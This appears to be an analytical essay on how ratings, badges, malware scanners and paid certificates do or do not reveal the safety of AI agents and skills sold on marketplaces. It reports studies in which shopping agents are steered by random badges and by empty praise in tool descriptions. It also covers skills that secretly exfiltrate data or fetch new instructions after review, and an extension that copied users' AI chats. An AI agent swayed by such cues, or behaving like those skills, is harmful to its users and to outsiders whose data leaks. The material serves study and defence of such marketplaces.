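Buyers can judge reliability much more easily than safety, at least when failures are common. An agent that mismatches one invoice in ten will almost certainly make a mistake within its first 29 invoices. If it mismatches one in 1,000, a firm with 50 invoices a day would need about three months to be equally sure of seeing a mistake.

Buyers can pass this knowledge on to others through ratings. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto's *Beyond the Stars* (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants, in turn, saw earlier participants' ratings of two paid quizzes, then chose one of the quizzes or a fixed payment. When one quiz was easier for everyone, the ratings raised earnings, mainly because more people chose the easier quiz. When participants under 30 did better on one quiz and those over 50 did better on the other, the ratings left average earnings unchanged. Showing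 each age group only its own ratings solved the problem. Filtering ratings by language might similarly help buyers of an invoice agent that works well in English but badly in Japanese.

These were good conditions for ratings, because participants knew what they had earned and 97 percent left a rating. With AI agents, a customer may not know that the work is wrong. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a contract in fluent legal prose but mixes up which party has to compensate the other. No error message appears, and the customer has no reason to complain. The problem gets worse when agents hire other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 61 percent of the time. A customer who sees a wrong answer can't tell which agent caused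 it.

Mittal points out that ratings also go out of date when a developer quietly replaces the model behind an agent. Every update restarts the count towards the 30,000 uses needed to detect a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) also lists model updates among the things that weaken reputations in markets run by agents, along with sellers who can easily take on a new identity.

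### Harm that users never see

A skill that secretly copies passwords looks exactly like a safe one to users, so they can't tell the difference however often they use it. This makes safety a credence attribute, meaning one that buyers can't judge even after use, and more ratings don't help.

Star ratings did not reveal which browser extensions (small programs that people add to a web browser) were spying on users. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2016) compared 218 extensions that spied on users with all the others in Google's Chrome Web Store. The spying extensions had similar average ratings, numbers of ratings and numbers of users. Of the 218, 190 had more than 10,000 users each, and fewer than half had any comments. The researchers concluded that users were mostly unaware of the spying. The study is ten years old, but a user today can't see an agent's background traffic any better than an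 extension's.

Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, found that rule-breaking extensions stayed in the Chrome store for months or years, although 86 percent of them closely resembled items that the store had already vetted. Antivirus software would rarely have warned users, since it detected only 1 percent of the extensions that the store itself flagged as malware.

An agent can harm people who aren't the marketplace's customers. If an invoice agent leaks a firm's client list, the clients lose their privacy, but they never bought anything from the marketplace, so they can't take their business elsewhere or leave a rating. The marketplace loses business only if the clients complain to the firm and the firm leaves, or if the law makes someone pay for the harm. An agent may even earn good ratings by harming outsiders. For example, a customer who wants an agent to file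 false refund claims will give five stars to one that does it well.

### Ratings compared with expert tests

Even for ordinary products, star ratings are a poor guide to what experts measure. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. Given two products, the one with the higher user rating did better in the tests only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, according to a summary by CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university. The ratings also failed to predict resale prices, which should be higher for products that last.

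Some of the mismatch arises because many of the averages were based on too few ratings. In a published reply, Winer and Fader (2016) argue that the low correlation is unsurprising, partly because customers differ in what they want and how they use a product. The quiz experiment supports this, since ratings there stopped helping on average once participants' strengths differed. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, buyers still learn little from a product's stars about how it would perform in a laboratory.

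The result is compatible with the eBay simulation because the two studies measured different things. Hui and colleagues asked whether ratings predict the next customer's satisfaction, using simulated buyers who corrected for missing ratings, while de Langhe and colleagues compared ratings with a technical measurement. A safety label is a technical claim, and customers are usually even less able to check it than a product's performance.

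### People choosing among good and bad AI systems

People also find it hard to judge a whole market of AI systems, even when they see every mistake. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and participants found out immediately whether they had been right.

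The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad and how much participants knew about them. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score that was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones, like a badge with a 100 percent true-positive rate and a 33 percent false-positive rate. Another 30 participants, who faced nine bad systems out of ten, also saw a data-quality score that let them identify the good one with certainty.

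The table leaves out those 30 participants. Its last column compares people who saw the accuracy score with people who saw only names.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Decisions handed to an AI system | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

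Participants used AI less when more of the systems were bad, as the accuracy constraint requires, but they didn't cut back enough. When nine systems were bad, one picked at random was right 22.5 percent of the time, while Erlei and colleagues expected participants to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. Participants still handed a third of their decisions to AI. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their guesses didn't improve significantly with practice.

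The researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so participants could learn about the market as a whole but not about any one system. Customers of a real marketplace can avoid a listing after a bad experience with it. But the experiment was easier than real life in that participants saw the result of every decision immediately. They would have had no feedback to learn from if a harm had been hidden.

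The accuracy score helped people choose better systems but didn't make them use AI more often, so a marketplace that earned a commission on each use would have gained nothing at first from displaying it, although its customers were better off. The full information did increase use, from about 33 to 58 percent of decisions when nine systems were bad, and participants got three more answers right in every ten than those who saw only names. An accurate enough label can therefore increase sales. These participants still answered 42 percent of the questions themselves, which cost them an average of 147 coins.

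Labels from outside inspectors have also worked for qualities that customers can't see. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Without the grades, diners might eat at a restaurant for years without learning how clean its kitchen was. Public report cards in health care also influenced patients' choices, but they led to risk selection, in which doctors or hospitals avoid the sickest patients to protect their scores.

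### AI agents as buyers

AI agents have begun to shop for people, and they respond strongly to labels. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, ACES, where an agent must buy one of eight products. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and tags, so any difference in the agent's choices came from those changes. The table shows the effect on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

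| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The badge was assigned at random and was unrelated to quality, but the agents had no way to detect that. It still influenced them when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Instructing them to ignore position and prioritize price weakened the badge's effect.

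The buying agents always had to buy something, so the badge moved sales from one seller to another without creating new ones. A marketplace could still profit by giving the badge to expensive products. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer, the badge offset a price increase of 138 percent. A $95 invoice agent with the badge would be about as attractive to it as the same agent at $40 without the badge, and a 15 percent commission would be $14.25 instead of $6.

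In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 models and human shoppers chose between pairs of similar products. For 14 of the models, a higher rating made the agent more likely to choose a product, typically by 30 to 80 percentage points. For people the difference was 5 points, small enough to be due to chance. The agents often responded to which rating was higher, and the size of the gap made little difference. If ratings on a marketplace are bunched between 4.7 and 5.0, an agent may choose a product because of a meaningless difference of a tenth of a star.

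The exact figures depend heavily on the test, and also on the model version. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product shown and hardly responded to ratings. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that the same model tended to favour high ratings when choosing among Amazon sellers. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so the general pattern is more useful than any single percentage.

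Later studies suggest that how often agents choose a labelled product can be a misleading measure of the label's strength. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sales message, such as a claim to be the best-selling model, to one of two equivalent products and then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the agent chose the product with the message at least 95 percent of the time for each of six messages. The price increase needed to offset the message ranged from 1.6 percent for the weakest of the six to 21.4 percent for the strongest, or from 64 cents to $8.56 on a $40 product. These effects are much smaller than those of the ACES badge, but the shop supplied that badge, and the products and most of the models were different.

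Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the test closest to an AI marketplace, had two small OpenAI models choose between tools in a registry. Several kinds of empty praise in a tool's description made the models about 43 percentage points more likely to choose it. A checkable technical detail helped no more than a single superlative. Praise also led the smaller model to choose tools that couldn't do the job, raising its share of wrong choices from 16 to 51 percent when one tool's numerical limit was too low for the task.

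Wang found that praise hardly ever drew the models to a tool that requested access to data it didn't need, with an effect of at most 3 points. The user's request stated that the task needed no personal data, which made the problem easier to spot. An agent can therefore act on a risk that appears in the listing, perhaps more consistently than a hurried person would, but a seller who intended to steal data would leave that risk out of the description.

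Shopping agents could also make checking cheaper. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that they buy small pieces of verified information, for example by paying 3 pence for a supplier's record of returns and disputes. Someone still has to produce that information, which for data leaks means testing for them.

Agents that can't check what they're being sold may refuse to buy. In simulated markets where an expert could sell a customer the wrong treatment, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found that AI customers never approached AI experts, even when the experts earned the same markup on either treatment. The customers' suspicion was mostly justified, and competition didn't seem to make the experts more honest. By contrast, agents trusted the shop's badge, so small differences in how a market is presented may determine whether agents trust too much or too little.

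*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models how a platform might treat such buyers, and finds that it has less incentive to serve consumers honestly. In the model, the platform and its sellers each learn by trial and error, without any agreement, that exploiting the agents' biases is profitable. The extent of this exploitation in practice probably depends on what the agents remember. An agent with no record of past purchases can't learn to distrust a badge that misled it, while one that keeps records for thousands of customers could notice a pattern that no individual would.

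### Publicised incidents

Marketplaces risk losing customers when products fail often or cause harm that victims notice at once, such as an emptied bank account. When harm is rare or hidden, buyers depend on a researcher, journalist or unusually careful customer to find and publicise the problem.

Buyers can learn a lot about a badge from a single public scandal. In the earlier example of 1,000 skills, 100 of them harmful, a strict badge went to five harmful skills and a lenient one to 50. Suppose each harmful skill with a badge has a 2 percent chance per year of being publicly exposed. The chance of at least one scandal in a year is about 10 percent with the strict badge and 64 percent with the lenient one. A buyer who initially thought the badge was equally likely to be strict or lenient should be 87 percent sure that it is lenient after a year with a scandal, and should still see a 29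 percent chance of that after a year without one.

This works only if buyers know how large the marketplace is and how hard people are looking for harmful skills. A marketplace with the strict badge and the same proportion of harmful skills, but ten times as many skills overall, would also have 50 harmful skills with badges and just as many scandals. A marketplace that searches for harmful skills and announces what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that removes them quietly or never looks. Fear of bad publicity could therefore encourage a marketplace to hide its mistakes as well as to make fewer of them.

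A marketplace could also collect commissions on harmful skills for months or years before anyone exposed them, if the skills last as long as the rule-breaking Chrome extensions did. Buyers might then lose trust suddenly, especially if AI agents do the buying. Cherep and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect of endorsements by telling agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. After a scandal, the developer of a popular shopping agent could give it a similar instruction about a badge, and millions of customers would stop relying on that badge overnight. The developer would have less reason to do this if it also owned the marketplace. OpenAI, for instance, runs both ChatGPT and the directory from which ChatGPT recommends apps, so it would be telling its own agent to distrust its own reviews.

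## Badges and scan results issued by the marketplace

Buyers rarely catch a false safety label, so they depend on how carefully the marketplace awarded it. The marketplace decides the rule for earning the label, how to check compliance, the pass mark, the reward for passing and how to treat later changes. In any of these decisions, it could favour its sellers or make a mistake because it lacks money or skill. An outsider who sees only the label can't tell which happened.

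### From rule to reward

Google publishes most of its rules for the Chrome Web Store. Google's *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges* describes the "Featured" badge, which goes to extensions that are well designed, easy to use and built the way Google recommends. Google's staff check each candidate by hand before awarding it. These criteria mostly concern design, but 9to5Google's *Chrome Web Store adding Established Publisher and Featured extension badges* (2022) quotes another, "respecting the privacy of end-users". A buyer could therefore reasonably take the badge as a label of safety as well as quality.

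Developers can nominate their own extensions for the badge. According to Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*, a nominated extension must have no active policy violations, and its core features must work without further payment. Developers can't buy the badge, but it is worth money to them because extensions with it may rank higher in search and appear in promotions on and off the store.

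The store automatically gives its other badge, "Established Publisher", to developers who have verified their identity and kept a clean record. New developers need at least a few months to earn it. Nearly 75 percent of all extensions qualify, so the badge is little reason to favour any one of them, although a buyer might learn something from its absence.

Automated checks need a numerical pass mark. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a scanner built on a language model gives each agent skill a threat score from 0 to 1. Skills that score 0.70 or more are labelled "malicious" and those from 0.50 up to 0.70 are labelled "suspicious", so a skill at 0.49 gets the same clean verdict as one at zero. The researchers also rescanned 89 listings and got the same verdict 84 percent of the time. Most of the changes involved listings that were already suspect and close to a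 threshold.

A dishonest seller can exploit this variation by uploading a harmful skill under several names. If each copy has an even chance of passing its scan, three copies give the seller an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one through. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, saw criminals republish the same malicious skill under new names and accounts, though probably as much to survive removal as to retry a scan. Either way, a test that scans each skill once will understate how many harmful ones receive a clean label.

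### eBay's stricter badge

In 2009 eBay, which takes a share of each sale, replaced its PowerSeller badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that fewer sellers could earn. Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, used the change to study how a badge's strictness affects a market. They compared hundreds of product categories, because the new rules took the badge from many sellers in some categories and from few in others.

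A stricter badge changes what buyers can infer about sellers who don't have it. Suppose 200 excellent sellers satisfy 99 percent of their customers, 300 decent ones satisfy 95 percent and 500 weak ones satisfy 85 percent. If excellent and decent sellers have the badge, sellers with it average 96.6 percent and sellers without it average 85 percent. If only excellent sellers can earn it, the averages rise to 99 percent and 88.75 percent, although no seller has improved. Excellent sellers gain because the badge now distinguishes them from decent ones. Weak sellers gain and decent sellers lose because the badge no longer distinguishes between them.

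As this predicts, the researchers found that more new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become scarcest, and that these sellers were more likely to come from the top or bottom of the quality range. A stricter "verified" badge on an AI marketplace could similarly attract better developers and also make it more worthwhile to offer poor agents without the badge.

eBay's decision is hard to square with a simple story in which commissions always loosen labels. It fits better with the search experiment described earlier, in which eBay buyers who saw better sellers were more likely to return. But it is one decision by one company, and nobody knows how strict the badge would have been if eBay had charged no commission.

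### When the reward for the top label is too large

A generous reward can ruin a label even if buyers understand exactly what is going on. Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, models sellers who each start with an honest rating, which is the one they would have if nobody interfered, and who can pay to display a higher one. A seller with honest rating *a* chooses the displayed rating *z* that maximises

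*r*(*z*) + ρ*D*(μ(*z*)) − κ*C*(*a*, *z*)

Here μ(*z*) is the share of sellers displaying *z* who are good, and ρ*D* is what the seller earns from buyers who judge by that share. *C* is the difficulty of getting from *a* to *z*, and κ is how costly manipulation is for this seller. *r*(*z*) is a reward for the rating itself, such as a better place in search results. If too many bad sellers display five stars, buyers will trust five stars less and ρ*D* will fall. But five stars will still earn a better place in search results, so sellers will still have a reason to pay for them.

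Once the reward for the top rating is large enough, sellers either keep their honest rating or pay for the top one. Suppose a marketplace has 500 good agents and 500 bad ones, with honest ratings of 4.0, 4.9 or 5.0. Under a moderate reward, 60 percent of sellers at 4.0 and 80 percent of those at 4.9 pay for a 5.0. Under a large reward, those shares rise to 90 and 95 percent. A buyer looks at one agent at random. Buying a good agent gains the buyer $20 and buying a bad one loses $20, so the buyer buys only if more than half of the agents with the same rating are good.

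| | No manipulation | Moderate reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents showing 5.0 (share good) | 250 (80%) | 760 (55%) | 940 (51%) |
| Agents showing 4.9 (share good) | 300 (67%) | 60 (67%) | 15 (67%) |
| Agents showing 4.0 (share good) | 450 (22%) | 180 (22%) | 45 (22%) |
| Average gain per buyer | $5.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |

With either reward, a 4.9 is a better sign than a 5.0, because no bad sellers pay to reach 4.9. Knowing this helps a buyer little, since so few agents display a 4.9. Nguyen proves that once the reward is large enough for sellers to behave this way, increasing it further never makes the ratings more useful for any decision a buyer faces. The increase has the same effect as changing some of the lower ratings to 5.0 at random, which can only remove information. As the reward keeps growing, nearly every seller displays the top rating and the ratings become worthless.

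This result depends on the assumption that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating manipulate equally often. In the example, 80 percent of both kinds leave 4.9, so the mix of sellers who stay at 4.9 doesn't change. The assumption is doubtful. Nguyen cites He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's evidence that the Amazon products with purchased reviews were mostly of low quality, and acknowledges that the result may fail if manipulation itself reveals quality.

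If only the bad sellers in the example pay under the moderate reward, in the same proportions as before, 37 percent of agents showing 5.0 are good, compared with 91 percent of those showing 4.9. Buyers avoid perfect scores, buy at 4.9 and gain $3.60 on average instead of $2. The ratings still lose value, but much less of it. Labels are therefore more likely to lose all their information through ordinary exaggeration, which tempts all developers, than through malware, whose authors have far more to gain from a top label than honest developers do.

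The model also holds quality fixed and contains no commission, so the reward in it can't lead developers to build better agents, as operators of real marketplaces would hope. A store that charges nothing can still offer a large reward for a label, as Google does by ranking "Featured" extensions higher in search. Developers can't get a clean scan result with fake reviews, but they can keep rewriting a skill until it passes, and a bigger reward gives them more reason to try.

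### Three scanners on ClawHub

ClawHub, the free registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, is the best-studied AI marketplace. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined all 65,175 skills listed there on June 22, 2026. Of these, 77.86 percent had neither a star nor a comment from other users to guide a choice. Yet 85.06 percent of the skills the researchers could read contained signs of powerful abilities, such as running commands on the user's computer or connecting to the internet.

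Users are left with the results of three scanners. One uses a language model to judge each skill, another searches the skill's files for risky patterns without running the files, and the third, VirusTotal, collects the findings of many antivirus engines. All three produced a usable result for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 of those, or 38 percent. Of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 446.

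To find out which scanner was right, two security specialists judged 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged 69 for specific concerns, such as privacy or money, that needed human review. A flag did not mean that the skill was malicious.

The share of skills needing review that a scanner flagged (its sensitivity) ranged from 21.67 percent for the pattern search to 61.06 percent for the language model. If "no flag" counts as a badge, these results can be converted into the badge's true-positive and false-positive rates.

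| What a skill needs for the badge | Sound skills that get it (true-positive rate) | Skills needing review that get it (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No flag from the language model | 81% | 39% |
| No flag from the pattern search | 95% | 78% |
| No flag from VirusTotal | 85% | 75% |
| No flag from any of the three | about 69% | about 35% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's other figures. The 180 skills represent a pool of 276, of which about 107 needed review. The scanners cleared 154 of the 276, and the specialists would have flagged 24.16 percent of these, or about 37. A badge that required three clean results would therefore still go to about a third of the skills that needed review, and three in ten sound skills would not receive it.

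The pool contains less than half a percent of the 61,990 skills and includes only those whose current version exactly matches files archived in March. Skills updated since then are missing, and they may be more or less risky than the ones included. Because the pool is so small, the language model's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 70 percent. Other specialists might also set a different threshold for "needs review".

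The scanners' errors suggest weak tools more than favouritism, because they run in both directions. Many questionable skills appear clean, which looks like inflation, but many of the warnings were also undeserved. The specialists saw no problem with about a third of the skills that the language model flagged, or with about half of those that VirusTotal flagged. At least one scanner flagged 39 percent of the 61,990 skills, and a marketplace that simply wanted its sellers to look good would be unlikely to put warnings on so many listings.

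The warnings are mild, however. The language model labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious". Users who see "suspicious" on more than a third of listings will probably learn to ignore it, and the label can become as uninformative as a common badge.

ClawHub kept growing despite inaccurate scan results, from 33,399 skills in March to almost twice as many by June. New listings fell sharply after March, but development of OpenClaw itself also slowed by June, so fading interest in the agent is a more likely cause than distrust of the labels. Nobody pays for these skills, so the accuracy constraint, which works through sellers' lost earnings, has little effect on them.

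### Harsh labels and flattering ones

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared labels across marketplaces using 238,180 skills. On Skills.sh, a directory of skills stored on GitHub, the marketplace's scanners gave failing results to between 3.79 and 13.76 percent of skills. On ClawHub, the figures were 36.20 percent for VirusTotal and 41.93 percent for the registry's own scanner.

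To check whether ClawHub simply has worse skills, the researchers also ran the same two tools on both marketplaces. Cisco's tool flagged 16.74 percent of skills on ClawHub and 14.04 percent on Skills.sh. A tool based on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8 percent and 27.28 percent. These gaps are much smaller than those between the marketplaces' own scanners, so most of the difference in the published labels probably comes from the choice of scanner. The tools agreed as little here as in the later ClawHub study. Of 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five tools had checked, at least one tool flagged 8,402, and all five flagged only 33.

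Holzbauer's team suspected that the scanners flagged too many skills because they checked each one in isolation. A command that deletes files looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a disk-cleanup project. The team sampled skills that both the Cisco and GPT-5.3 tools had flagged and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15, or 0.52 percent, remained suspicious.

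That figure is probably too low. The model received at most 200 lines of documentation and three files of 100 lines each, and the 15 include only skills that matched their project, so a malicious skill hidden in a harmless project would not count. Two researchers inspected 18 of the projects by hand and found all of them benign, but 18 clean results can't rule out a malicious rate as high as 15 percent. The sample also contained no ClawHub skills. Even so, the scanners clearly raise many false alarms.

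Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what "safe" means. Pandey's team scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace and found signs of malicious intent in 5.4 percent. The researchers read 140 of the benign listings in full and found no missed threat, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1 percent. But the scanner also called 1,306 of the 1,621 listings that could do the most damage if something went wrong benign. A skill that can read private messages and send data over the internet may have an honest author, in which case Pandey's team would call it benign, while the specialists in the ClawHub audit might well have sent it for review.

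Even the same scanner's results vary widely between studies. VirusTotal failed 36 percent of ClawHub skills in the early-2026 comparison, but the June figures from Xiong and Zhang imply that it flagged only about 8 percent. In *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it flagged 31 percent of ClawHub's software-engineering skills, also in June. The three studies covered different sets of skills and may have sorted VirusTotal's results differently, so a lower figure in a later study is poor evidence that ClawHub had become more lenient.

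The study by Cao and colleagues also reports the most flattering labels. SkillNet, another skill marketplace, grades safety as Good, Average or Poor. It graded 81.9 percent of its software-engineering skills Good, 18.1 percent Average and none Poor. But on ClawHub, 48.3 percent of software-engineering skills were marked as suspicious by at least one of two scanners. SkillHub scores skills on security and five other qualities. Its scores were mostly high, and the researchers suspect that they do little to separate good skills from bad.

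SkillNet's results could mean that it keeps dangerous skills out or that its grading is too lenient. The study did not test the skills independently, so its results can't show which explanation is right. It found 722 skills listed on more than one marketplace, and a researcher could compare the labels each skill received. If SkillNet graded a skill Good and ClawHub labeled it suspicious, at least one of those labels would need explaining.

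### Changes after the check

A scan covers one version of a skill on one day. Some skills fetch further instructions from the internet each time they run, so their developers can change what the skill does without touching the file that the marketplace checked. Beurer-Kellner's team at the security company Snyk found such skills on ClawHub in February 2026. They made up 2.9 percent of all skills there and 21 percent of the 76 that the team had confirmed as malicious. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out. Snyk sells security tools and gains from alarming findings, but it named the eight, so others could check them.

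Skills can also change without their authors' knowledge. Most software relies on components that other people maintain, and a developer can "pin" a component so that the software always uses the same version. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that declared such components had at least one that was not pinned. If someone takes over that component, the skill changes with it. Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar weakness on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, which send users to GitHub for the files. Attackers could have taken over seven abandoned GitHub projects hosting 121 skills, including one skill with 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this.

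Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension, shows how much harm an update can do after an extension has received a label. It promised to protect users' privacy, and had over 6 million users, an average of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews and a "Featured" badge. In December 2025, Koi Security, which sells tools for detecting harmful software, reported that the extension was copying users' conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension sent the conversations to the developer's servers even when the VPN was off, and users could stop this only by uninstalling it.

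The copying began with an automatic update on July 9, 2025. The company disclosed in the extension's privacy policy that it collected AI conversations and used them for marketing analytics. New users saw a prompt that mentioned "ChatAI communication", but people who had installed the extension earlier never did. The same code was in seven other listings from the same developer on the Chrome and Edge stores. The eight listings had more than 8 million users in total, and seven of them had a "Featured" badge.

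Koi Security concluded that Google's reviewers had either missed the code or seen nothing wrong with it. Another possibility is that Google awarded the badge before the code was added in July 2025. That would excuse the original review, but not keeping the badge up for the next five months. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, the company also reviews existing items periodically. It either did not review this one again during those months or did so and left the badge in place.

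Google withdrew the badge soon after the report, and the extensions had disappeared from the Chrome store by December 18, according to The Hacker News. Google did not confirm whether it or the developer had removed them. Microsoft also removed its badges, and the Edge versions were gone by December 23. As with the spying extensions in the earlier studies, the ratings had shown no sign of a problem, and the label changed only after an outside company had read the code.

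### Errors on stores that charge nothing

Commissions can't explain most of these errors. ClawHub charges none, and Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory point to files that anyone can download from GitHub, so there is no sale for them to take a share of. The studies report no commission at SkillNet or SkillHub, but they didn't look into either marketplace's fees. Google closed the Chrome Web Store's payment system in 2021, and Urban VPN was free. Google also had a reason to catch the extension, which was copying conversations with Google's Gemini.

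The cost of checking, especially by human reviewers, is a better explanation. In the study by Holzbauer and colleagues, comparing a skill with its surrounding project by computer cost just under one cent. At that price, checking all 65,175 ClawHub skills would cost about $630. If a specialist earning $60 an hour spent half an hour on each of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner had flagged, the reviews would cost about $724,000, and ClawHub has no sales income to pay for them. Google could afford such reviews, but it earns nothing directly from an extension, so it has little financial reason to repeat them after every update.

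A marketplace can also save money by using a weaker scanner. In *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), the share of threats detected ranged from 35 to 95 percent depending on which of four language models did the judging. A marketplace that chose a model for its low price could end up issuing very flattering labels without intending to. If it also earned commissions, it would have a second reason to choose that model, and an outsider could not tell which reason had led to the choice.

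A commission could also fund better checks. A marketplace that earns $6 a month from one subscriber to the invoice agent would recover the cost of a $30 review in five months. A free registry gains only a better reputation from the same review.

None of these studies scanned a marketplace that charges a commission, so they can't show whether labels on Salesforce's AgentExchange or the AWS Marketplace are more or less accurate than those on ClawHub. Paid products are also harder to study. Anyone can download and inspect the files that make up a skill, but most paid agents run on the developer's own servers, so researchers can see only their inputs and outputs. An audit would need the cooperation of the marketplace or its sellers.

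## Certificates that sellers pay for and labels they fill in themselves

Outsiders can rarely inspect a paid agent's code, so many of the claims in its listing come from an auditor the developer hired or a form the developer filled in. Labels from either source can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the marketplace's commission.

### The certifier's fee

Under the issuer-pays model, the seller pays the certifier a fee that usually stays the same however well the product sells. Suppose an auditor charges $10,000 a year to certify the invoice agent, which has 500 subscribers at $40 a month. A marketplace that takes a 15 percent commission earns $36,000 a year from those subscribers. If the certificate doubled the number of subscribers, the marketplace would earn another $36,000 a year, while the auditor's fee would still be $10,000.

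The auditor is tempted to be lenient because it could otherwise lose the client to a less strict competitor. It also has less reason than the marketplace to worry about disappointed buyers, since they never paid it anything. It suffers only if its reputation becomes less valuable to future developers.

### A model of credit ratings

Economists have studied issuer-pays most closely in credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a bond or similar investment is to default. The companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*.

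The rating agency first posts its fee. It then receives a signal about the investment that is correct with probability *e*, and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published, so an agency that proposes a bad rating earns nothing. Finally, investors decide how much to buy. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's motives, while others trust any rating they see.

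An agency with a bad signal can tell the truth and lose the fee, or lie and risk its reputation. If the investment defaults, investors find out that the agency lied and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore lies when

fee > *e* × *p* × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the future profit it would lose. After a bad signal, the investment really is bad with probability *e*, and a bad investment defaults with probability *p*.

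The same calculation applies to an auditor of AI agents. Suppose the fee is $10,000, the audit is right 90 percent of the time, and a ruined reputation would cost the auditor $100,000. If an unsafe agent has a 20 percent chance of a public breach, lying costs the auditor $18,000 on average, which is more than the fee, so it tells the truth. If the chance is only 5 percent, lying costs $4,500 and the auditor passes the agent. It lies whenever the chance is below about 11 percent. An auditor can therefore most safely inflate certificates for hidden harms, such as secret copying of data.

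Sophisticated investors can make this calculation too, which limits what an honest agency can charge. In the second case, they would disbelieve any certificate that cost more than $4,500, knowing that the auditor gained more from lying. Trusting investors don't make the calculation, and an agency that inflates its ratings makes its money from them. Suppose a certificate brings the developer $20 a year in extra profit from each trusting customer, and lying costs the auditor $9,000 on average. With 900 trusting customers, the developer would pay up to $18,000, so the auditor does better by inflating. With 200, the developer would pay at most $4,000, so the auditor does better by being honest. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies inflate ratings most in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer.

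Competition has mixed effects in the model. A second good rating adds less than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for an inflated rating than a single agency could. But each also has less future business to protect. Competition has a clearer effect on shopping, because the issuer can look at both ratings and publish only the one it likes. Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency often serves the market better than two. Shopping works even if every certifier is honest. If each auditor wrongly passes 10 percent of unsafe agents, and their errors are independent, a developer who tries three of them has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one pass for an unsafe agent.

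They cite several studies that fit the model. The quality of ratings fell as the agency Fitch took business from its larger competitors, and ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. Agencies also rated the products of large issuers more favourably, as the model predicts for clients who bring in a lot of business. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the business.

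The model probably overstates how much reputation deters agencies from lying, because it assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. A customer whose data leaked from a certified agent would rarely find out what the auditor had seen, so an auditor could keep its reputation through several such failures by blaming bad luck.

### When reputation restrains a certifier

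Bolton and colleagues mostly treat the value of a reputation as fixed, but they summarise a 2008 model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which it rises and falls. In that model, a single agency can go through cycles, rating honestly until investors trust it and then using that trust to sell inflated ratings. It has less reason to be honest when more of its business comes from complex products. A new certifier's clean record is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once buyers rely on it.

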